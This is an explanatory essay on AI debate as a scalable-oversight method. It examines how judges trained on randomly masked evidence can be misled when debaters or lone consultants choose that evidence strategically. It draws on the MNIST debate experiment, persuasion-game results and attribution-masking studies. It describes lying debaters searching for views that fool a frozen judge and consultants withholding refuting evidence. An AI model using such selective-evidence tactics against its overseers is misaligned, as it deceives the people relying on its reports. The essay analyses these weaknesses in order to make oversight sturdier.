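# Distribution shift between how debate judges are trained and how debaters select evidence

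## Debate before a judge who sees only part of the evidence

Debate is a method for training AI systems in which two models defend answers to the same question and a weaker judge decides which did better. Both models train on the verdict as their reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways in which people, or models they already trust, can supervise more capable systems. In many debate experiments, the judge sees only a small part of the evidence, such as six pixels of a picture or a few quotations from a story, and the debaters choose which part. A judge trained on randomly selected evidence then has to rule on evidence that the debaters selected to win. Its average accuracy on random selections can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in a debate.

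Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, in the original plan a human, reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning, and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. In their running example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can follow each point once an agent raises it. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game,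 which Irving and colleagues claim explicitly and treat as an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for hope, an analogy with complexity theory. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations can solve the problems in the class NP by checking one agent's answers. If two perfect players debate before the same judge, it can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. As Irving and colleagues acknowledge, the judge in this analogy never makes a mistake; its only limit is computing time. The judge in their own experiment, a network that guesses a digit from six pixels, is wrong about two times in five.

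Debate has since become a working training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was *r*, the share of the eight votes she received, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. Researchers still count debate among the main approaches to scalable oversight (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026).

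### Why the judge sees so little

In 2018, most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so it was hard to find a debater more capable than its judge. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked and limited how much of it they could pass to the judge. In their words, "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'". By 2026 it was easy to find a debater that was better at mathematics than its judge, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could let their judge read the whole solution.

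Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) applied the same device to language in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters read science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters, which the human judge could not read. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, so one round of debate revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) adopted the design for debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and explained why they needed it. When they had GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, that had all the information needed to answer the questions, the debates did not improve the judge's answers. They also noted that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer for itself, so hiding the story makes the judge rely on the debaters.

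Some researchers object to using hidden evidence as a stand-in for superior reasoning, and their complaints are fair. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called the limit on such judges artificial and argued that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally also come from differences in several abilities. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage. They infer that some of the gain came from debaters fetching evidence, not from the judge checking it better. But Irving and colleagues' original proposal also restricts what the judge sees, for a different reason. A question may come with an input too large for any human to take in, such as a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet, so the agents reveal small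 pieces of it.

This kind of debate works only if the revealed evidence is genuine. As Irving and colleagues put it, two agents cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In an image game, a debater names a pixel and the judge receives its true value. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software checks every quotation against the story and marks the ones that match, and the judge is told to trust only those.

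No such check can control which evidence is chosen. A true quotation can mislead if the next paragraph retracts it, and the harm is easiest to see when nobody has an interest in quoting that paragraph. This happens in consultancy, a comparison protocol in which one agent chooses the evidence and argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, though in other versions the consultant picks its own answer. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is also judging a consultancy.

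Khan and colleagues labelled the causes of the 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in their main test. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they could not easily tell an honest consultant who had none from a dishonest one who was withholding it.

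### Random views in training, chosen views in use

A few terms make the problem precise. A view is the part of an input that the judge sees, and a mask is the record of which parts are shown and which are hidden. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its true class, *m* for a mask and *x<sub>m</sub>* for the resulting view. A random-mask judge learns from views drawn at random, without regard to what the image contains. Its parameters θ are chosen to make the average error small over images and random masks:

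$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{random}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_m)\big]$$

In a debate, each debater looks at the whole image, works out how the judge would react to different views, and picks its part of the mask *m* accordingly. The mask therefore now depends on *x* and θ. If the judge is also frozen, meaning nobody updates it while the debaters optimise against it, nothing in the process corrects the errors they find in it.

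This is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Shift often has an outside cause, as when a medical classifier moves to a hospital with different scanners. Here the protocol itself causes it, and the inputs shift in a particular direction because the debaters look for whatever views suit them. Kenton and colleagues suspected a related mismatch in the language models they used as judges in 2024, since developers tune such models mostly to answer questions directly and much less to weigh two opposed arguments.

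The original proposal for debate acknowledged distribution shift in general but set it aside. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the paper, describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals and leaves robustness to other techniques. The paper's main concern about robustness is whether debate *adds* problems beyond those that any method would face. A judge that trains on random views of the evidence and then rules on views chosen by debaters has such an added problem, and the paper's only experiment used such a judge.

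### The MNIST experiment

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. Irving and colleagues built their judge from a convolutional network in a TensorFlow tutorial and changed only the input. The network received two layers, one marking which pixels were visible and one giving their values, with zeros everywhere else. They trained one version on 6 pixels per image and another on 4, always drawn at random from the pixels that were not black. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 48.2% with 4, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

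Because only nonzero pixels could be drawn, even the random draws depended partly on the image's content. Every visible pixel marked a place with ink, so the judge learned to rely mostly on the positions of six such pixels.

After its training, the judge stayed frozen. Training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the true answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without them. One player had to argue honestly for the true digit, and the other had to lie. Both declared a digit at the start and then took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had 6 (or 4). The player whose digit had the higher logit, the raw score that a network assigns to a class before it turns scores into probabilities, won. The logits of the other eight digits did not count. Fixing the roles in advance tested whether the game rewards honesty. If the honest player wins on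 an image, honesty is the better strategy there, and an agent trained to play well would learn to use it.

Neither player was a trained network. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the strongest Go programs of the time, which tries out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before every move the search ran 10,000 rollouts, each following a line of play down to a complete set of pixels and asking the judge for its scores. To decide which pixel *a* to explore next from position *s*, it used the term

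$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n_s}}{1 + n_{s,a}}$$

Here *K* is the number of nonzero pixels in the image, *n<sub>s</sub>* counts how often the search has tried any pixel from position *s*, and *n<sub>s,a</sub>* counts how often that pixel was *a*. The term is large for pixels the search has rarely tried. Since the factor 1/*K* is the same for every pixel, the term includes no learned estimate of which pixels are good. The player then made the move with the most visits.

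The debaters had unlimited access to the judge network on the test images. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limit in which the debaters have no generalisation error but the judge does. A digit with 150 nonzero pixels, roughly the MNIST average, has about 14 billion different six-pixel views. The six-pixel judge trained on 3.84 million views (30,000 batches of 128), spread over the whole training set. Its 59.4% accuracy measures performance on typical views, but a debater searching for pixels to reveal has no reason to choose typical ones.

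Irving and colleagues ran the game in two forms. With precommitment, the liar names one false digit at the start and has to stick to it. They played nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. Without precommitment the judge picks the highest logit among all ten digits, and any wrong pick is a win for the liar. These are the honest player's win rates:

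| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | mean of both | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | mean of both | 74.4% | 88.9% |

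The headline comparison, 59.4% without debate against 88.9% with it, uses two different measures. The 59.4% is how often the judge's top choice among ten digits is right. The 88.9% is how often the true digit outscores the one digit the liar has declared, even if a third digit outscores both. The figure for debate without precommitment, 74.4%, is directly comparable to the 59.4% because the judge again chooses among all ten digits. On that measure, debate added 15 points with 6 pixels and 11.5 points with 4, which is a clear gain but much smaller than the headline one.

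Precommitment helps the honest player so much because it leaves only one lie to refute. If the liar has declared an 8, the honest player can use every pixel to rule out an 8, and can choose a different set of pixels for each other lie. A liar who has declared nothing can start by hinting at an 8 and switch to a 3 if that works better, so the honest player has to rule out nine digits with one set of three pixels. Irving and colleagues take this as a small illustration of why short debates can be powerful, since stating in advance what you will argue reduces the number of arguments the other side has to cover. Precommitment also makes the order of play matter less. The second player has an advantage because they can react, but with 4 pixels, moving second gives the honest player a 17.4-point advantage when the lie can change and only a 2.9-point advantage when it cannot.

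Irving and colleagues made one adjustment that slightly favoured the honest player. The search is noisy, and a liar who gets the best of nine games benefits from luck, so they averaged three runs of each lie. The result does not depend on this averaging. Without it, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with 6 pixels and 83.8% with 4.

When the judge saw six random pixels, its mistakes were scattered over many pairs of digits. In debate, they were concentrated on two false answers, 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Most of the ink in a 5 falls where an 8 could also have ink. A 5 is recognizable because it lacks ink where the 8 closes its loops, and the honest player could not show that ink was missing. One black pixel in the right place might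 have settled the debate. Irving and colleagues report no games in which players could reveal black pixels, so this explanation remains a guess, though the shapes of the digits make it plausible. If it is right, these errors have more to do with which pixels the rules let players reveal than with how the judge interpreted them.

On the whole, though, the shift helped the judge, which did better with chosen pixels than with random ones despite never having trained on chosen ones. The explanation in OpenAI's post is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie, so six pixels picked half honestly and half maliciously are much better than six random ones. The post describes a game in which the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar picks pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share.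 The honest player answers with pixels from the top right corner, which is blank in most 6s. A random draw would often miss that corner.

The honest player's 88.9% win rate surely comes partly from pixels that are really informative, but some of it may come from errors in the judge that happened to favour the truth. Both players searched against the same frozen network with the same 10,000 rollouts. If an odd scatter of ink raises the judge's score for a 5 for no good reason, a player defending a true 5 can use it as freely as a liar can. The published results give no way to separate the effect of such errors from that of informative pixels. A high win rate is therefore evidence that honesty has an advantage between two equally strong searchers, but much weaker evidence that the judge classifies images correctly from pixels the players choose.

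Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. They did not test consultancy, in which a single agent would choose all six pixels and claim whichever digit the judge will score highest. Without a count of how often such an agent claims the true digit, we cannot tell from their results how far a lone persuader would exploit this judge. We also cannot tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent, rather than from having the pixels chosen by someone who could see the picture. A later study of image debates, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, made this comparison.

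## Three ways a judge accurate on random evidence goes wrong on chosen evidence

The term "distribution shift" covers three different errors that a judge trained on random masks can make on chosen views. The judge may have to extrapolate, because it saw almost no views of that kind in training. It may weigh the visible evidence correctly but ignore that somebody picked it. Or it may have a few weak spots that random views seldom hit and that debaters search for. More training on random views reduces the first error and, to some extent, the third, but not the second.

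### Views the judge has hardly seen

Training on random views reduces the judge's average error, which rare kinds of views barely affect. On an MNIST digit with 150 inked pixels, six chosen at random almost never fall within a single 3 × 3 block. By a generous estimate, fewer than 20 of the 3.84 million views used to train the six-pixel judge would be clustered this way. A consultant who picks all six pixels could show such a cluster every time. The judge would still score each digit, but training would have done very little to make those scores accurate.

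This is a coverage error, and it is a fault in the network because each digit produces such a cluster at a definite rate, which the network would learn from training on more clusters. Researchers in feature attribution routinely feed classifiers partly hidden inputs and have measured how large such errors get.

### Views that someone picked

A judge can be wrong even without coverage errors. Suppose each input has ten features, each 0 or 1. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.6 in class A and 0.4 in class B, independently of the others, and the two classes are equally common. The judge sees three features. If it has learned perfectly from random views, each 1 multiplies its odds on A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so three 1s give odds of 1.5³ = 3.375, or a 77% belief in A. That belief is exactly right on random views, and the judge saw this case often in training, since 14% of random views consist of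 three 1s.

Now a debater for A chooses the three features. It shows three 1s whenever the input has them, which is 98.8% of the time in class A and 83.3% in class B. From three 1s, the judge can therefore infer only that the input contains at least three. The correct odds for A are 0.988/0.833 = 1.19, a probability of 54%, but the random-mask judge still assigns A 77%.

In general, with *x<sub>m</sub>* for the view and *m* for the mask as before, Bayes' rule gives

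$$p(y \mid x_m, m) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_m)\; P(m \text{ chosen} \mid x_m, y)$$

The left side is what the judge should believe after accounting for the choice of evidence. Random-mask training teaches the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability that the selector would choose this mask if the class were *y* and the shown features had these values. Suppose the debater picks at random among its 1s. When three particular features are all 1, the debater shows exactly those three 3.8% of the time in class A and 10.8% of the time in class B, because an A input usually has more 1s to pick from. The ratio, 0.351, lowers the odds of A over B from 3.375 to 1.19.

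Statisticians met the same problem in surveys and trials with missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) explain in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* The probability of the observed pattern of gaps may depend on the observed values, but it must be the same whatever the missing values are.

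So selection can be far from random and still harmless. If a judge asks for features one at a time and bases each request only on the answers so far, the factor of 1.5 per 1 stays correct. The debater breaks this condition because its choice also depends on features the judge can't see. It is more likely to show these particular three 1s when the other seven features contain few 1s.

Rubin's second condition, which applies to Bayesian inference, is that the parameter of the missing-data process is distinct from the parameter under study. For a judge, this means the true answer must not influence the choice of evidence by some other route. A debater who argues for A only when A is true breaks this condition too, but in a way that helps the judge.

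The choice of which evidence to show can even convey the answer without the evidence's content. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when classes are free of noise, a selector can encode the answer by showing only one feature per input.

The MNIST judge learned a selection rule, though nobody intended it to, because the chance of drawing a given six inked pixels depended on how much ink was hidden. Any trained judge learns how the rule that produced its training views makes some views more likely than others, depending on what is hidden. Its judgments can go wrong when a different rule produces the views it has to judge.

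### What an opponent adds

Suppose two debaters see the same ten-feature input. The one arguing for A shows three 1s, and the one arguing for B shows three 0s. The 1s and 0s cancel, so the random-mask judge assigns 50% to each class. This time 50% is correct, because both classes are equally likely to allow this display. In each class, 82% of inputs have at least three 1s and three 0s.

The belief is also useless. The judge should be 84% confident in A when the input has seven 1s and 16% confident when it has three, but sees the same display in both cases. The judge learns something only when one side cannot find enough evidence to show. If B's debater cannot find three 0s, A is the right answer 93% of the time.

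The table shows the share of correct verdicts in each arrangement. Debaters who don't have enough favorable evidence make up the number with whatever other evidence is left, and the judge picks a side at random when it considers both equally likely to be right.

| What the judge sees | Random-mask judge | Judge who knows the selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features at random | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 3 features picked by A's debater | 52.2% | 57.7% |
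| 3 picked by A's debater, 3 by B's | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 6 features at random | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| all 10 features | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Adding an opponent helps the naive judge, which now does as well as the informed one. It doesn't help the informed judge, even though that judge now sees twice as many features. Both would do much better with six random features.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) derives the general version. In its "feature debates", the two sides take turns revealing true features of the world. The judge updates correctly on the features' values but ignores the possibility that the debaters selected them strategically (a limitation noted in a footnote). When the features are independent evidence, their effects add up on a logarithmic scale, and each side does best to show its strongest pieces. The judge's final error on that scale is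 the difference between the two sides' unshown evidence. In an input with seven 1s, A's debater leaves four 1s unshown and B's leaves no 0s, so the judge's odds for A are too low by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

Kovařík and Carey also point out that a judge can limit this error if both sides show their strongest evidence first, because no hidden piece can then be stronger than the weakest piece shown. In the example, four features remain hidden, each worth a factor of at most 1.5, so the belief based on all ten must lie between 16% and 84%, a range too wide to help the judge much.

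The example is unfavourable to debate because all its features are equally strong, so no debater can find a decisive one. In pictures of digits, a few pixels can nearly rule out a false answer, so an opponent who can point them out is useful. But some questions favour the liar even when there is strong evidence. Kovařík and Carey describe a statement that is true only if *K* separate features all equal 1. An honest debater has to reveal all *K* of them to prove it, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any.

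### Views found by search

Third, a debater can search for misleading views that rarely turn up at random. Suppose an image is divided into 36 cells and the judge sees 4, which gives 58,905 possible views. If 1% of them (589) lead the judge to a wrong answer, a random view misleads it one time in a hundred. But a debater who can choose all four cells and test every combination on the judge will always find a misleading view. Even 300 random tries will turn one up 95% of the time.

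A judge that is right on 99% of random views, averaged over images, can fail on anywhere from 1% to 100% of images when a debater searches every view for one that fools it. The failure rate is 1% if all the bad views belong to 1% of the images, which fool the judge whichever view is shown, because searching then gains the debater nothing. It reaches 100% if every image has even one bad view, and a judge with exactly one per image would be right on 99.998% of random views.

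This can happen without a coverage error. Some 5s look like 8s when only four particular cells are shown, and a judge that calls such a view an 8 is making the best guess for a randomly chosen view. A judge that used the exact second factor of the selection formula would already discount the evidence to account for the debater's search. But when the debater searches against a neural network, that factor depends on the network's quirks, and nobody can specify it in advance.

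An honest opponent can help a great deal here, depending on how the bad views are distributed and who moves last. Suppose the bad 1% are scattered at random and each debater picks two cells. If the liar moves first, it needs a pair for which all 561 possible replies leave the judge misled, and such a pair almost never exists. If the liar moves last, the honest debater needs an opening pair that none of the liar's 561 replies can spoil. With 630 pairs to try, it finds one on about nine images in ten. Errors with a common cause, such as a tendency to mistake 5s for 8s, are not scattered at random, and the honest debater's chances are worse. Later image experiments measured how well debaters do with such searches.

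Swapping the order of moves is also an easy way to test a debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the swap changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this test, the MNIST game looks much better with precommitment, which made the order of play matter far less.

### How a judge who knows the rule should read the evidence

In principle, the judge can correct for informative selection by conditioning on the choice of evidence as well as its content. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is paid to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, and who may say only true things but need not say everything. In a simpler example, a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads, and the listener must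 estimate how likely the coin is to favour heads.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a speaker who reports three heads from ten coin flips and leaves out the other seven results. Almost any probability that the coin favours heads could be right, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker settled on those three flips beforehand, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

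Economists study the same situation as a persuasion game, in which an interested party can withhold information but the listener can verify whatever it does show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible buyer also wonders what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

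In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker may not need competition if they are strategically sophisticated enough and have good knowledge of the relevant variables and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, though it reduces the need for sophistication and knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

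The ten-feature example shows why a sceptical judge doesn't need an opposing debater. Suppose A's debater can show any number of features instead of only three, and the judge counts every hidden feature as a 0. Hiding a 1 would then weaken the debater's case, so it shows every 1. The judge gets the right count and reaches 73.3% accuracy, the same as if it had seen the whole input. The table also fits the point about opposed interests, since adding B's debater made the naive judge as accurate as the informed one.

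Debate protocols, however, limit what debaters may show, so a judge cannot learn everything through scepticism alone. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied the smallest interesting case. Each of five aspects of a question supports one of two outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one that most aspects support. Two debaters know which outcome each aspect supports, but the listener does not. A debater can raise only aspects that favour its side, and the whole debate allows only two arguments. The 32 possible states are weighted equally, and the listener announces in advance which arguments will win.

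| Form of the debate | Listener's rule | Mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | any two arguments win | 10 |
| One debater gives two arguments | best possible | 4 |
| Each gives one argument, at the same time | best possible | 5 |
| One gives an argument, the other replies | best possible | 3 |

The first rule fails in all ten states where the speaker has exactly two aspects in its favour, because the speaker can always show both. The best rule for one speaker divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires two arguments from the same group. A speaker with three or more aspects in its favour can always meet this requirement, but a speaker with exactly two can meet it in only four of the ten states. By restricting which pairs of arguments count, the rule cuts the listener's mistakes from ten to four without the listener seeing any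 more evidence.

Letting an opponent reply to the first debater reduces the judge's mistakes, but having both speak at the same moment raises them from four, with a single speaker, to five. The best rule for replies looks odd because it treats equally informative arguments unequally. If the first debater raises aspect 3, for example, only aspect 4 defeats it. Any other reply counts as an admission that aspect 4 is on the first debater's side. Glazer and Rubinstein think people reason this way about ordinary arguments, such as when someone answers a report on Tuesday's television with one on Thursday's and the listener starts to wonder about Wednesday's.

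They also describe a related result by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker can show only one of several equally informative signals. The listener does best by putting the signals in a fixed order and inferring that every signal before the one shown was unfavourable.

This trick also works on the ten features. The judge can number them and assume that A's debater always shows its *first* three 1s. If the third is feature 5, then two of the first five features must be 0s. The debater has an incentive to show the first three, because showing later 1s would lead the judge to infer more 0s. The judge should now side with A if the third 1 comes at or before feature 5, which raises its accuracy from 57.7% to 68.3%. That is higher than with three random features and the same as with six. The debater shows the same three 1s as before, so all the improvement comes from how the judge interprets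 their positions.

Giving debaters a little more freedom in what they may say helps even more. In Glazer and Rubinstein's game, a listener who could demand three arguments from one speaker would make no mistakes. The listener would also make none if the first debater claimed, without proof, that three aspects favored their side, and the second could win only by proving one of those claims false, which takes a single piece of evidence. Here, how much evidence the judge sees matters less than whether the opponent has a definite claim to attack.

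### What the judge has to know

All these results assume that the judge knows what the debater wants and what evidence it could have shown. The numbers change a lot when either assumption fails.

First, the right belief depends on the debater's aim. Three 1s should make a judge 54% confident in A if the debater would have argued for A regardless, 77% confident if nobody chose them, and practically certain if the debater only argues for the true class. A judge facing an even mixture of honest debaters and debaters who always argue for A should settle at 70%, which is too low when the debater is honest and too high when the debater always argues for A. Khan and colleagues' human judges faced the same problem when a consultant produced no contrary evidence.

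In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kingreaper suggested that a seller paid by the owner of box B could argue weakly for box A, so that a listener who marks down weak arguments chooses B. Marking down a weak case is therefore safe only if the listener knows who is paying the seller. In a zero-sum debate with assigned sides, the judge knows which side each debater wants to win, which is one of the better arguments for the format.

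How much the debater was allowed to show matters just as much. The sceptic who counts every hidden feature as a 0 is right if the debater could have shown them all. If the rules allow only three, the same sceptic sees three 1s, assumes seven 0s and puts A at 16%, when the correct figure is 54%. Limits on length also remove a useful signal. Yudkowsky observed in the discussion that belief should rise while a clever arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when he stops, because stopping means he has run out. A debater who must always show exactly three features rarely reveals that it has run out.

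A judge who fully understands the game may still not know how to interpret the arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein show that their three-mistake rule can be an equilibrium, meaning the listener has no reason to abandon it after hearing the arguments. But the same game has another equilibrium, which they call particularly natural, in which both debaters raise the first suitable argument in numerical order, and it produces seven mistakes. Some listeners also can't apply the best rule. If the listener can only sort the aspects into two familiar categories, such as cities in the Far East and cities elsewhere, the best rule for a debate with replies makes seven mistakes, while an equally simple rule for a single speaker makes only four. The advantage of having an opponent therefore depends on the judge being able to use a fairly complicated rule.

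*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every inconvenient argument because somebody selected it. Such an argument can still justify a belief of 54% rather than 50%.

A neural network judge isn't given the debater's rule for selecting evidence, so it would have to learn the rule from examples. In the ten-feature game, the learned rule would stay accurate, because once the judge has learned to assign 54% when shown three 1s, the debater has nothing better to show. With images, the debater searches for views that win with that particular judge. When the judge changes how it interprets a view, different views win, and the rule it learned may no longer describe what the debater does.

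## What attribution research found about masked inputs

Feature attribution researchers encountered coverage errors before anyone trained a debate judge. Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it affected a model's output. LIME, a common method, switches regions of an image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the classifier's output. Other methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

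Nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network relied on, so researchers have to test attribution scores indirectly, usually by hiding the highest-scoring parts of an image and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls. A steep fall should mean that the highest-scoring parts were the ones that mattered. But a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier may fail on it for that reason alone. To separate these two causes, attribution researchers trained networks on randomly masked inputs, much as Irving and colleagues trained their debate judge.

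### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how misleading the usual test can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They took ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on altered photographs, it got 63.53% right. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest came from the altered photographs being unlike those it was trained on.

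Their own test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), includes retraining. For each attribution method, they scored every pixel in the training and test images, blanked the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five new networks on each altered dataset. Poor performance by the new networks counts in a method's favor, because the blanked pixels must then have held information that the remaining pixels could not replace. Testing 18 methods on three photo datasets took 1,350 training runs.

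They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve uninformative features were gone. Accuracy probably fell without retraining because all 16 features shared some noise, and the original model used the uninformative ones to cancel it. Blanking them disrupted the cancellation.

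On photographs, the basic attribution methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did much better. The original SmoothGrad also combines 15 but did worse than a single estimate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour the scores were meant to explain. They also note that if two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

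Retraining leaves another bias, related to the shape of the mask. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it cannot add information about what the network relied on. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing step did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's confounds.

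Smoothing helps because it gathers the blanked pixels into patches, and patches destroy more information than scattered pixels do. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of 200 bird species with two masks that ignored the image entirely. One blanked pixels at random, and the other blanked a single random rectangle of the same area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share of image hidden | Random pixels hidden | One rectangle hidden |
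|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a scattered tenth of the pixels in a photograph of a bird still gives a rough picture of the whole bird, while masking a large rectangle can hide it completely. The number of visible pixels is therefore a poor measure of how much a view reveals to a debate judge. A judge trained on scattered pixels has also seen almost no compact patches, which a debater may well prefer to show.

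### What a network does with a blank

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding part of an image means replacing its pixels with other values, which can themselves affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. As they removed more patches, the predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph with black squares scattered over it looks a bit like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new predictions had little to do with the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first.

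This bias made attribution scores close to meaningless for the ResNet. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours for the hidden regions, and the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones would. In the usual deletion test, removing the regions ranked highest by a random explanation changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing those ranked highest by LIME's explanation of the ResNet.

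Vision transformers can leave out parts of an image instead of painting over them. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a vector that also carries the patch's position, and can process any set of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden patches. The transformer's answer usually stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when it did change, it tended to move to a related class. Training with half the patches removed made the ResNet's answers much steadier but made little difference to the transformer, which was much less affected by missing patches to begin with.

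A debater could easily exploit a judge with the ResNet's bias, and might win the argument for "crossword puzzle" just by leaving the right pattern of black squares. Dropping tokens prevents this, but the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so a transformer can also respond to the pattern of visible patches. The main tests also removed patches at random or in order of relevance, which is a much weaker test than a debater's search for the most misleading set.

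The same problem occurs with text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of hiding words from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to classify sentences. They deleted the words, replaced them with a special mask token, set their vectors to zero, blocked the model's attention to them, or averaged the model's predictions over plausible substitutes. They hid the same words each way, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, probably because BERT's original training had included the mask token.

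### Training the classifier itself on masked inputs

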